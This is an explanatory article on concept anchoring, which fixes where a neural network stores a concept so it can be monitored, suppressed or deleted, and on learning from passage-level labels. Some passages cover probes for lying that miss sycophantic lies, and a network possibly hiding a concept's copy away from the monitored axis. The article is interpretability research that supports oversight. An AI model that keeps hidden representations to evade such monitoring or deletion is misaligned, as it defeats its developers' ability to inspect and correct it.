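# Fixing where a neural network stores a concept, using labels on whole passages

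## The problem: labels on passages, concepts in token states

Concept anchoring trains a neural network to represent a chosen concept at a known location in its internal numbers. The concept can be as simple as the colour red or as hard to define as lying. Engineers who know the location can monitor it while the network runs, suppress the activity there, or delete the part of the network that serves the concept. The technique is part of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks represent and compute things. Interest in it comes mostly from AI safety. For example, a developer who wants to release a model without a dangerous ability would like to know where that ability is located.

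To fix where a language model stores a concept, a training procedure needs labeled examples of that concept. A person, or more often a program, labels a whole passage as containing the concept. But the network has a separate state for each token, and perhaps only one or two of those states relate to the concept.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher, tests anchoring with a miniature colour-mixing language, described in a grant proposal on Manifund. One line in this language is "red + blue = purple". In the simplest version, each colour name and each sign is a single token, so this line has five. A small model learns from such lines to predict the last token.

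Fraser's model, like most current language models, is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process as a running vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. For one token at one layer:

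h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the vector coming in, h′ is the vector going out, a is what the attention heads add, and m is what a small feed-forward network adds. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, while attention heads take information from one token's vector and add it to a later token's vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it.

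A token state is this vector for one token at one layer. Each state in Fraser's model has 64 numbers. The model has four layers, so the colour line produces 20 token states, not counting the initial vectors. Because of attention, a state can hold a lot of information unrelated to its own word. The model has to produce "purple" from the state at the equals sign, so that state must hold information about both red and blue. The state at "red" holds no information about blue, because blue comes later in the line.

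Ordinary prose is messier. Consider this paragraph:

> Dana told the buyer that the car had never been in a crash. She had paid for the repairs herself in May.

An annotator marks the passage "contains a lie". The false words are all in the opening sentence, but nothing shows them to be false until the word "repairs". A model that processes text from left to right could represent the lie as a lie only from about that word on. It might do so at that word, at the final full stop, or faintly at several tokens, and nobody can tell which by looking at the text.

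Both examples have a sequence label, which is a yes-or-no label on a whole passage. Tokens whose states represent the concept are its carriers, and the other tokens are bystanders. In the colour line, "red" is clearly a carrier, and the equals sign is arguably one too. In multiple-instance learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with labels on groups, the passage is called a bag and its states are called instances.

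### Concepts as directions

A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and the working assumption behind anchoring is that a concept corresponds to a direction the arrow can point in. For example, *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) takes 80 word pairs, such as water/agua and rain/lluvia, and uses each pair to build a vector from one language to the other inside Gemma, an open Google model. If "the Spanish for" is a single direction, all 80 vectors should point roughly the same way.

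The usual measure of "roughly the same way" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Suppose states had only three numbers and red were the direction (1, 0, 0). A state of (0.8, 0.6, 0) would then have a cosine of 0.8 with red, an angle of about 37 degrees. Subtracting its red component would leave (0, 0.6, 0), which has no red and is otherwise unchanged. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) forces every state to length 1, so the cosine is just the numerator.

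Whether a cosine counts as high depends on how many numbers a state has. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.13 for Fraser's 64 dimensions and about 0.01 for the 8,192 of a large model. States in a real model also vary along far fewer directions than they have numbers, but plain cosine gives equal weight to the directions along which they barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared directions for truthfulness from different kinds of text and tested how well their similarity predicted whether a detector built on one kind would work on another. Plain cosine accounted for 56% of the variation, while a version that weights each direction by how much the states vary along it accounted for 98%.

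Some concepts need more than one direction. Hue, for example, is circular, so representing it takes two dimensions. Such a concept occupies a subspace, which is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, spanned by several directions. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as part of a channel that some layers write into and later layers read from.

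None of this fixes where a given concept will lie. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So nothing in ordinary training favors putting red on axis 1, and red will probably lie at an oblique angle to all the axes.

### Searching afterwards or choosing beforehand

Researchers usually train the network first and search for the concept afterwards. They collect token states from text with and without the concept and fit a probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction. Fraser objects in the Manifund proposal that this search may be incomplete. If the network has spread a concept over several redundant directions, the search may find only some of them, and suppressing those may leave the others intact.

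His own toy models show how easily this can happen. He trained one on colour names and hexadecimal colour codes (#f00 is red), never mixing the two in one line, and it learned different internal representations for each. When he added lines that mixed them, the model could combine a name with a code, but the representations stayed separate. Anyone who looked for red using only colour names would have found only one of the model's two representations of red.

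For lying, the evidence comes from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, ranging from definitions to ethics, and the probes transferred well from one kind to another. But they failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to suit the user. They scored about 0.55 there on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team also extracted a series of truth directions, removing each from the states before looking for the next. The first five, all at right angles to one another, each separated true from false with high accuracy across the domains, so a search that stopped at the first would have missed the others. However, a probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on all of them, so a search could succeed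 if the researcher already knew which kinds to include.

Anchoring instead picks a direction before training, then adds a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) that pulls labelled states towards it. Fraser and Wielopolski argue for acting early because a network's internal organisation sets during a critical period early in training and is hard to reshape afterwards. They also expect little downside, since few of the concepts in a large model matter for safety and training can arrange the rest without anchors.

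Anchoring guarantees a known place to look and intervene, but it does not solve the completeness problem. Pulling red towards axis 1 does not stop the network from keeping a second representation of red somewhere else. If the labels covered only colour names, #f00 might well stay wherever training put it. Whether the anchored place holds everything relevant has to be tested empirically.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

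People say that a method "finds" a concept when they may mean any of these:

- detection, deciding whether a passage contains the concept at all;
- token localisation, picking out the tokens that carry it;
- fixing the direction, establishing which direction or subspace of the token states represents it;
- removal, taking away the ability that depends on it.

Success at one of them is weak evidence of success at the next. A detector for red could label every passage correctly by checking the state at the equals sign, without using the state at the word "red". That would be fine for many purposes, and researchers sometimes discard information about position deliberately. A team at Anthropic using sparse autoencoders, which break a token state into a long list of features, found that even short transcripts yield thousands to millions of feature activations. They tried averaging the residual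 stream over a speaker's whole turn before applying the autoencoder. This gives one manageable description per turn but no longer shows where in the turn anything happened.

Knowing the carrier does not settle the direction either. The state at "red" also has to hold whatever else the model needs at that position, and many directions will separate red lines from other lines about equally well. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used two methods to fit a direction for derailing in an 80-layer language model whose responses sometimes derail, applying each method to two separate halves of the data. Both methods distinguished derailing responses from normal ones about equally well on new items. The simpler method subtracts the average normal state from the average derailing one, and its two directions had a cosine of 0.82. The other method, a regularised regression, gave two directions with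 a cosine of only 0.29, which is far above chance for a model of this size but still means they were quite different. So a direction can score well on detection even if different data would have produced a different direction.

The same study then subtracted the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore the component if it is subtracted at only one. Derailments fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50 on one half of the data and from 23 to 5 on the other, while subtracting a random direction changed almost nothing. The direction clearly contributes to the behaviour, but some of the behaviour evidently doesn't depend on it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a similar partial effect across 472 pairings of a concept with a model, though it measures the separation between states with and without the concept, not the model's behaviour. Subtracting the concept's direction removed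 66.3% of that separation on average.

A direction can detect a concept well and still be useless for controlling the model. When Ying and colleagues added their truth directions to the internal states of a smaller Llama model, most of the directions specific to one kind of statement slightly widened the gap between right and wrong answers, but the general direction narrowed it. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which the team suggests is a likely reason for the result, so it is a reason for caution rather than a general rule.

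### Coarse, wrong and missing labels

Cheap labels have three defects. One is that they are coarse, because a label covers the whole passage without identifying which tokens carry the concept. "Contains red" applies to all five tokens of the colour line. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes how GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations that occasionally appeared in its English training documents. "Contains French" would have been a correct label for such a document, but irrelevant to nearly every token in it.

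A false positive is a label on a passage that lacks the concept. A virology filter that reacts to the word "virus" will mark an article on computer security. A filter for lies might mark a paragraph whose speaker was honestly mistaken.

A false negative is a passage that has the concept but no label. For example, if the second sentence about Dana's car were missing, no annotator could catch the lie. If training ignores unlabelled passages, it only loses an example, but if it treats a missing label as a "no", it teaches the network something false.

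Labeling whole passages is normal at the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained models on about 500 million documents. At one document a minute, a person would need more than 4,000 working years to label them. An automatic classifier instead scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A document that fills the 2,048-token window of the larger model, which has 28 layers, gets one score but produces 57,344 token states.

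When a concept is rare, most of the positive labels can be wrong even if the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains a lie, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly marking 1% of the others. In a million passages, it will mark 900 that contain lies and 9,990 that do not, so about 8% of its positive labels will be right.

Metadata about where a text came from is the other easy source of labels. Rathi and Radford, who wanted to keep medical knowledge out of a model, needed a small test set of clean medical and non-medical text. They started by labeling articles from the biomedical database PubMed as medical and papers from other archives as non-medical. They then used a language model to remove false positives (non-medical articles labeled medical) and false negatives (medical articles labeled non-medical). Labels on whole articles were also too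 coarse, so a last pass removed unrelated tokens from the articles that were left.

Repairs like that are practical for a test set, but a whole training corpus is much larger. Rathi and Radford's best source of token labels was a sparse autoencoder on a 9-billion-parameter model, and they judged that running it on the whole corpus would take too much compute. They used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate it. The autoencoder's labels were noisy, and the classifier disagreed with them on 11% of tokens.

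The defects also compound. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks "green + blue = cyan" as containing red. None of the line's five tokens carries the concept, but a training rule that pulls the most red-like token's state towards the red direction will still pull one of them.

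## Anchoring a concept to a chosen direction

Anchoring is easiest to test in a network without tokens, where every label belongs to a single state. Fraser and Wielopolski published their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested it on autoencoders for colour. An autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Here the input is one colour, given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. An encoder turns it into a state of four or five numbers, and a decoder turns the state back into a colour. A network that can no longer represent red will rebuild it as a different colour, and the error is easy to measure.

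The training colours form a grid of 512, with eight levels for each channel. Each run draws from the grid 96,064 times, so the network sees every colour about 188 times. Only 83 ± 8 of those draws carry the label "red". A formula sets the chance that a draw gets one:

P(label) = 0.08 × [r (1 − g/2 − b/2)]^8

Pure red gets the label on 8% of its draws, orange on about 0.8%, and cyan never. The program assigns the label separately on each draw, so the same colour can have it in one batch and not in the next. By this formula, pure red gets about 15 labels in a run, and the other labels go to neighbouring colours.

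The paper reports that under 0.1% of samples are labelled, but it counts every draw as a sample, and the colours repeat. Each example is shown to the model 188 times, which would not happen with a language model that reads each document once.

### What each term of the loss prevents

The network divides each encoder output by its length, so every state z has length 1. Without this step, the network could satisfy the other terms by changing the lengths of states instead of their directions. It could satisfy a pull towards the anchor by making labelled states longer, or a push off an axis by shrinking every state.

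A separation term then stops the states from bunching up in one small region, where an intervention on one colour would hit many others. It is the average, over all pairs of states in a batch, of

(z_i · z_j)^100

Because the power is high, the penalty is large only for pairs that are very close together. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds a penalty of 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds less than 0.0001. Related colours can therefore stay near each other as long as they don't converge on the same point.

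The anchor term fixes the location of red:

1 − z · v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The anchoring loss is 0 for a state that points along the anchor, 1 for a state at right angles to it and 2 for a state that points the opposite way. It applies only to labelled draws. Without it, training would leave red at an arbitrary oblique angle.

A subspace term is used for hue and other concepts that need a plane. It is the sum of z_i² over all the axes outside the chosen ones. If the chosen axes are 1 and 2, the term is 0.64 for the state (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). The term keeps hue off the other axes but does not determine how hues are arranged within the plane. In one experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski used this term alone, without anchoring red, and then deleted both chosen axes. The errors for red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

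Two repulsion terms keep other colours out of the reserved place. One is max(0, z · w), which pushes states away from a direction w. The other is the sum of z_i² over the reserved axes, which pushes states off those axes in both directions. The whole objective is:

loss = reconstruction error + λ_s × separation + Σ_k ℓ_k λ_k Ω_k

Each Ω_k is one of the attraction or repulsion terms, with weight λ_k. The switch ℓ_k is 1 for every draw if the term repels. If the term attracts, the switch is 1 only for draws with the right label. Repulsion therefore needs no labels, but it also acts on the 92% of pure-red draws that are unlabeled and pushes them off the axis that red should occupy.

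Changing the terms' weights during training resolves that conflict. In the networks built for deletion, repulsion starts strong and clears the axis, then the anchor dominates from around step 200 of 1,500. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed set of weights that worked in any of their experiments. The schedule in *Experiment 2.9.1*, their public notebook for these networks, reduces all the extra terms to zero by step 1,425, so the network trains on reconstruction alone in the last few steps.

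### Suppression and the cosine-squared relation

Suppression subtracts from a state its component along the anchor, while the network runs and without touching its weights:

z′ = z − (z · v) v

Because z and v both have length 1, z · v is simply cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The displacement is therefore

z′ − z = −(cos θ) v

and its length is |cos θ|. A state at right angles to the anchor doesn't move at all, one at 60° moves by 0.5, and a perfectly aligned one moves by 1, which leaves it at zero.

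The decoder turns this displacement into a change of colour. A smooth decoder is roughly linear over short distances, so the output changes by about J(z′ − z) = −(cos θ) Jv, where J is the matrix of the decoder's local slopes. Mean squared error averages the squares of the three colour errors, so it is proportional to cos² θ, and a state at 60° has a quarter of the error of an aligned one. The linear approximation is the weak step, because a displacement of length 1 is not short when the states lie on a sphere of radius 1.

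Even so, the prediction held up well. In the network that Fraser and Wielopolski selected, the squared similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error across colours (R² = 0.99). This similarity is a score they designed from hue, saturation and brightness, not the measured angle. For vivid colours, it falls linearly from 1 at red to 0 a quarter of the way round the colour wheel. A good fit therefore supports both the claim that the decoder is close enough to linear and the claim that training gave each colour a cosine with the anchor that matches its similarity to red. The labels did not specify this second property, called grading, because each label was only a yes.

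The fit is only approximate for individual colours. Orange has a similarity of 2/3, so its error should be 4/9 of red's, or 0.126. *Experiment 2.4.1*, the notebook for this network, gives 0.154. For yellow, the predicted error is 0.032 and the measured error is 0.046.

For pure red, Fraser and Wielopolski expected an error of about 1/4. Suppression leaves the decoder with almost nothing to read, so its output depends on its own constants. If these produce a middle grey, the error is

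[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4

The measured error was 0.284. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because any grey between black and two-thirds brightness would give an error between 0.22 and 0.33. The network rebuilt red as a dark grey, so it clearly no longer reproduces red, but we can't tell from this value why the error was 0.284.

### Why deletion also destroyed cyan

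Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the encoder weights and bias that write to axis 1 and the decoder weights that read from it. The ablation takes effect before the network rescales states to length 1, so the rescaling stretches whatever remains of a state back to full length.

When Fraser and Wielopolski did this to the network that had handled suppression well, it lost both red and cyan. The table gives the increase in error for each colour in two networks, one trained with attraction only (*Experiment 2.4.1*) and one trained with both attraction and repulsion (*Experiment 2.9.1*).

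| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
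| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Cyan is the opposite of red, with full green and blue and no red. The network had placed it near (−1, 0, 0, 0), at the other end of the same axis, so deleting the axis removed both colours. The loss neither required nor prevented this arrangement. The team had also confined vivid colours to a plane to get a tidy colour wheel, but that wasn't the cause. A network with only the red anchor also lost cyan on deletion, with an error of 0.25.

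Suppression spared cyan because the code in *Experiment 2.4.1* applies the formula above only to states within 90° of the anchor. Without that limit, the formula would have moved cyan to zero too, since cos θ is −1 there and the displacement has length 1. The same notebook includes an operation that allows an almost exact comparison with ablation. It rotates every state on the red side until it is nearly at right angles to the anchor, keeping its length at 1. This is roughly what ablation does, but only on one side. Red's error was 0.333, the same as under ablation, and cyan's did not rise. So the network had separated red from cyan well enough for an operation that can treat the two ends of an axis differently, which zeroing weights can't do.

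*Experiment 2.8* tried to fix the problem by pushing everything away from the anti-red direction, but in the single network it tested, the results got worse. The far end of the axis emptied, but pinks, greys and greens moved into the red half. Deletion then left a washed-out spectrum of greens and blues, with errors as high as 0.74. *Experiment 2.9* attributes the failure to placing too many constraints on too small a network, and proposes adding dimensions and layers.

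In four dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.5, so most colours will overlap with any axis the designer picks. A language model's states have far more dimensions, so the toy model may be the harder case in this respect.

The final design has five dimensions and an extra hidden layer, and it repels all states from both the anti-red direction and axis 1 as a whole. In the selected network, deletion raised red's error to 0.343 and did not affect cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski had expected about 1/3 because they assumed that a deleted red decodes to a random colour. If each output channel is uniform between 0 and 1, then (1 − r)², g² and b² each average 1/3, and so does the error. Again, other explanations fit the result, since a network that rebuilt red as plain black would also have an error of exactly 1/3. The prediction is also for an average, and a single network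 gives only one outcome.

Deletion in the final design also damages orange and pink. The paper's summary table shows harm only to red, but it covers just red, greys, and colours at least a quarter of the way round the wheel from red. The notebook includes the nearer colours, and there orange's error is about 40% of red's. This is the intended effect if the goal is to remove warm colours in proportion to their warmth, but it is unwanted if orange represents a harmless neighbour of a dangerous concept.

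The error from deletion grows more like the cube of similarity than the square. Fraser and Wielopolski suspect the rescaling step, and the geometry supports them. A state at angle θ has a component cos θ along the anchor and sin θ across it. Removing the former and stretching the latter back to length 1 moves the state by a squared distance of

cos² θ + (1 − sin θ)² = 2(1 − sin θ)

At a cosine of 2/3 this is 25% of its maximum, and at 1/3 it is 6%. Cubing the cosine would give 30% and 4%, and squaring it would give 44% and 11%. Weakly aligned colours are therefore affected less than under suppression, although orange and pink came out somewhat worse than the cubic curve implies.

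Rescaling also leaves a trace, because once axis 1 is removed, the encoder's output for red is unusually short before the network rescales it. An attacker with access to the weights might use this to work out which inputs the developer had tried to remove. Fraser and Wielopolski raise this possibility but leave open whether it could lead to a practical attack.

Another worry is that training on internal states might teach a network to hide what it represents. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later blog post, replies that no term penalises representing red and that the loss only guides where red goes. That is true of the anchor term, but the repulsion term penalises every unlabelled red example for lying on the reserved axis, and a network could lower that penalty by putting a copy of red elsewhere. The selected network evidently kept no usable copy, since its decoder could not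 rebuild red after the deletion.

### The selected networks and the other fifty-nine

All these figures come from networks chosen for their results. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks that differed only in their random seed. They measured how well each network rebuilt colours, how closely its states followed the intended layout, and how selective the intervention was, meaning the R² between error and similarity to red. They discarded a network if another was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. From the remaining networks, known as the Pareto frontier, they chose the most selective.

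The frontier makes no difference to the choice, because the most selective of all 60 networks is always on it. The headline R² values are therefore the best of 60 on the same measure that served to select them. *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1* give the full spread:

| Intervention | Best | Mean ± standard deviation | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (attraction only) | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 |
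| Weight ablation (with repulsion) | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 |

Suppression works nearly every time. Deletion usually works, but in the worst run the damage was almost unrelated to how red a colour was. Choosing among 60 networks is practical when each takes a minute or two to train. A lab that can afford to train a large model only once can't choose among runs, so the mean and worst case matter more than the best.

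Fraser and Wielopolski also attribute this variation to the rescaling. Suppose red is at (0.995, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). Deleting axis 1 leaves (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), which the network rescales to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so red comes out as whatever colour is represented there. The result depends on a small remainder that no term of the loss controls and that can differ from run to run.

A natural fix is to decide in advance where a deleted concept should go. In a July 2026 progress note on Manifund, Fraser wrote that he had repeated the deletion experiment and that defining such a target solved the problem of variation between seeds. He gives no new R² to compare with 0.86 ± 0.15, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The explanation is plausible because a fixed target replaces the uncontrolled remainder.

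### Bottlenecks and whitening

Other methods also assign concepts to axes during training, but most need more labels. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a dimension for each concept on a fixed list, and the network computes its answer from that layer. A bird classifier might score "red breast" and "hooked bill" and choose a species from the scores. A user can correct a score by hand and see the answer change. Fraser and Wielopolski note in their review of this work that the original version required labels for every concept, although later variants need far fewer. They also cite evidence that a dimension may not track the part of the input that its name suggests.

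Wrong labels should do more harm in a bottleneck than in an anchored network. The bottleneck's answer depends on the labelled scores, so a model that learns a concept wrongly has less useful information for its main task. In the colour networks, the labels never enter the reconstruction error. A wrong label there turns a state in the wrong direction, but the rest of the network can still learn to decode that state.

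Concept whitening replaces a standard normalisation step with one that decorrelates a layer's dimensions and then rotates them so that chosen axes line up with example inputs for each concept. According to Fraser and Wielopolski, this does not hurt performance but needs a moderate set of examples for every concept. Anchoring prescribes only a few directions and leaves most of the space alone, so a few dozen labels can be enough.

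### A label for every colour

Passage labels can be missing, wrong or coarse, and the colour experiments test only the first two defects. Labels were missing from 92% of the pure-red draws, and many labelled draws were not pure red. The experiments don't test coarse labels because each label applied to a single colour with exactly one state, so it was always clear which state the label referred to.

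The wrong labels were also of a kind that does little harm. Because the chance of a label rises with the eighth power of redness, mistakes land almost entirely on colours that are nearly red, such as orange, which grading requires to be pulled slightly towards red anyway. The virology filter that reacts to computer viruses makes a different kind of mistake, and these experiments give little evidence of how many such mistakes anchoring could tolerate.

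For language models, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest taking passage labels from metadata or an automatic classifier and applying a weak pull to every token in a labelled passage. They think this may be enough because the method tolerates noise. But random errors tend to cancel over many examples, while the error from a coarse label repeats. If only two tokens in a passage of 2,000 carry the concept, a uniform pull also acts on the 1,998 bystanders, and common words and punctuation would be pulled in every labelled passage. Repulsion might counteract the pull on bystanders. The autoencoder experiments could not settle this because they had no bystanders, but Fraser has since tested both forces in a small transformer.

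## What a passage label reveals about its tokens

Multiple-instance learning is the study of what a label on a whole passage, or on any other group, can establish about a single member.

The field began in drug design. A drug usually works by binding to a larger molecule, and it binds only if its shape fits. But a molecule keeps changing shape as its bonds rotate, so a chemist can measure whether it binds without learning which shape bound. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) compares this to a locksmith trying to work out what kind of key opens a supply room. Each member of staff hands over a key chain but won't say which key is the right one, and the locksmith can't try the keys in the door. Key chains from other businesses also help, because none of their keys opens the door.

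Each molecule is a bag, and its shapes are the instances. If y_i is the hidden label of instance i (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the label of a bag of r instances is

Y = max(y_1, …, y_r)

so a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is. This is the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning. It makes negative labels far more informative than positive ones. The five tokens of a colour line have 32 possible patterns of carriers and bystanders. "No red" leaves one pattern, while "contains red" rules out one and leaves 31.

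Dietterich and colleagues tested their methods on two small sets of molecules (92 and 102) that people had sorted by whether they smell of musk. Each shape a molecule could take was described by 166 numbers, mostly distances from the molecule's centre to its surface. The methods looked for a lower and an upper limit on each number, which together define a rectangle in many dimensions. An algorithm that tried to identify the responsible shapes predicted 89% of cases correctly, while algorithms that made no such attempt did very poorly. This is unsurprising, because a rectangle that has to enclose every shape of every active molecule will include many shapes that have nothing to do with binding.

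Whether the standard assumption fits text depends on what counts as an instance. In the paragraph about Dana's car, no single word is a lie, so a bag of words would be positive without containing a positive instance. The state at "repairs" can depend on the whole first sentence, so a bag of token states may well contain a positive instance. Other concepts may have no key instance. For example, a passage can flatter its reader through its overall tone rather than through any particular word. In *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008) mention other assumptions under which every instance contributes to the label, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know which assumption suits a real task. Recent work on language models often keeps the standard one. For example, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses it to derive labels for individual steps from labels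 on outcomes.

### Copying the label to every token

The simplest way to train on passage labels is to give every token the label of its passage. Theorists judge such methods by the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A method PAC-learns a family of rules if, given enough random examples, it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule with an error below ε. This must hold for any δ and ε chosen beforehand, whichever rule in the family is true and whatever distribution the examples come from.

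Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), showed that copied labels can meet this standard if the instances are independent. Suppose all the instances come independently from one distribution, and each is positive with probability p. Take one instance from each bag and give it the bag's label. If the instance is positive, the label is always right. If it is negative, the label is wrong whenever at least one of the other r − 1 instances is positive, which happens at the rate

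η = 1 − (1 − p)^(r − 1)

This rate is the same for every negative instance, because the other instances don't depend on it. The copied labels therefore contain one-sided random noise, meaning that only negative instances are mislabeled, each at random with this probability. Any method that can learn from examples with this noise can also learn from bags. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) add that every problem known to be efficiently PAC-learnable is also known to be learnable with one-sided noise, although nobody has proved that the first always implies the second.

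So under independence, passage labels are enough in principle, but the numbers are much less encouraging. The table assumes that one token in a hundred is a carrier.

| Tokens per passage | Bystanders with the wrong label | Passages with no carrier | Carriers among tokens labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 90% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

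When passages are 1,000 tokens long, a token from a positive passage has a 1% chance of being a carrier, the same as before labelling. Nearly all the usable information is in the negative passages, but only about 43 passages in a million are negative. On average, a bystander word appears in a negative passage once in every 23,000 occurrences. An anchoring rule that pulls every token of a positive passage towards the red direction would therefore pull nearly every token in the corpus.

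Real concepts cluster in a few passages, though, which reduces labeling errors. Suppose only one passage in a thousand contains a lie, and ten of that passage's 1,000 tokens carry the concept. Copying each passage's label to all its tokens then mislabels only about 0.1% of the tokens that don't carry the concept. But 99% of the tokens labeled positive still don't carry it.

Clustering also makes the error rate differ between bystanders. Words that tend to appear near lies get the wrong label much more often than words that appear everywhere. Varying passage length has a similar effect, because η rises with r. If reference lists occur mainly in long documents, "et al." will have a positive label more often than "the", whatever the concept is. Cutting documents into equal pieces would not fix this if each piece kept its document's label, because many pieces would then have a positive label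 but no carrier.

### Subtracting the bystanders

If the instances are independent and the share of negatives is known, there is a way to remove the effect of the wrong labels on average. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, proved that the true error on instances equals

R = E[L(x, 1)] + π E⁻[L(x, 0) − L(x, 1)]

L(x, 1) is the loss on instance x if its label is positive, L(x, 0) is the loss if its label is negative, and π is the share of all instances that are negative. E averages over every instance in every bag, and E⁻ averages only over instances in negative bags. The first term treats every instance in the corpus as positive, and the second uses the negative bags to correct the resulting error.

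For example, suppose 1% of tokens are carriers and each mistake counts as 1. A perfect detector calls 99% of tokens bystanders, so the first term is 0.99. It is right about every token in negative passages, so the second term is 0.99 × (0 − 1) = −0.99, and the total is 0. For a detector that calls every token a carrier, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.99, so the total is 0.99. Both totals equal the detector's true error, and neither calculation uses token labels.

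This somewhat supports the idea that repulsion can offset the pull on bystanders in anchoring. A word common in both positive and negative passages would be pulled in the positive ones and pushed in the negative ones. But the derivation applies the push only to negative passages, whereas Fraser and Wielopolski's repulsion term acts on every state, including carriers.

The formula has two requirements that text may not meet. First, bystanders in positive passages must look like tokens in negative passages. Words that tend to appear with the concept violate this, and so do the states of neutral words that have absorbed information about the concept through attention. Second, π must be known. If carriers occur independently, π^r is the share of passages that are negative, so π can be calculated from the passage labels. But in the clustered example, where 99.9% of passages are negative, this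 calculation would give one carrier per million tokens, when the true figure is ten per million.

Peng and Zhang report that their method performed almost as well as training with instance labels, on images and on newsgroup posts. But the negative bags in those tests held at most nine instances, and half of all bags were negative. They also warn that when the loss has no upper limit, a flexible network can exploit this by making L(x, 1) very large on the negative bags, which drives the estimate far below zero. The anchoring loss, 1 − cosine, can't exceed 2, so it would at least avoid this failure.

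### Guarantees for passages rather than tokens

Early theory concentrated on rectangles because of the musk problem. Long and Tan proved in 1996 that rectangles are PAC-learnable from bags if the instances are independent and the numbers describing each instance are independent of one another. In *On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (1998), Auer recounts that his 1997 paper with Long and Srinivasan dropped the second requirement. Blum and Kalai then reduced the number of bags needed to roughly d²r/ε², ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features.

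This number grows only in proportion to r, even as the noise rate climbs to 99.996%, because these results count errors on bags. Auer's algorithm first estimates how common negative bags are. If they are rare enough relative to the permitted error, it returns a rule that labels every instance positive. With one carrier per hundred tokens and passages of 1,000 tokens, such a rule would mislabel about 43 passages in a million and about 99% of the tokens.

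Token states in a passage depend on one another, and without independence even bags can be hard to learn from. Auer, Long and Srinivasan showed that if a method could learn rectangles from arbitrarily dependent instances, in time polynomial in d, r, 1/ε and 1/δ, then RP would equal NP. Fast randomised algorithms would then exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few theorists believe. The result covers the worst case over all kinds of dependence and applies to methods that must output a rectangle. The known evidence of hardness is weaker for methods that may output another kind of rule, where success would solve a long-standing problem about learning logical formulas. Neither result shows that the dependence in ordinary text makes learning this hard.

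Dependence between the tokens in a passage does little to increase the number of labelled passages needed, which is a separate matter from computing time. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) allows the instances (here, tokens) within a bag (a passage) to depend on each other in any way. It assumes only that the bags are independent draws and that the learner knows how instance labels determine the bag label. For yes-or-no rules, the number of bags needed then grows only with the logarithm of the largest bag size. For rules that give scores and must separate the two classes by a margin, it grows with a power of that logarithm.

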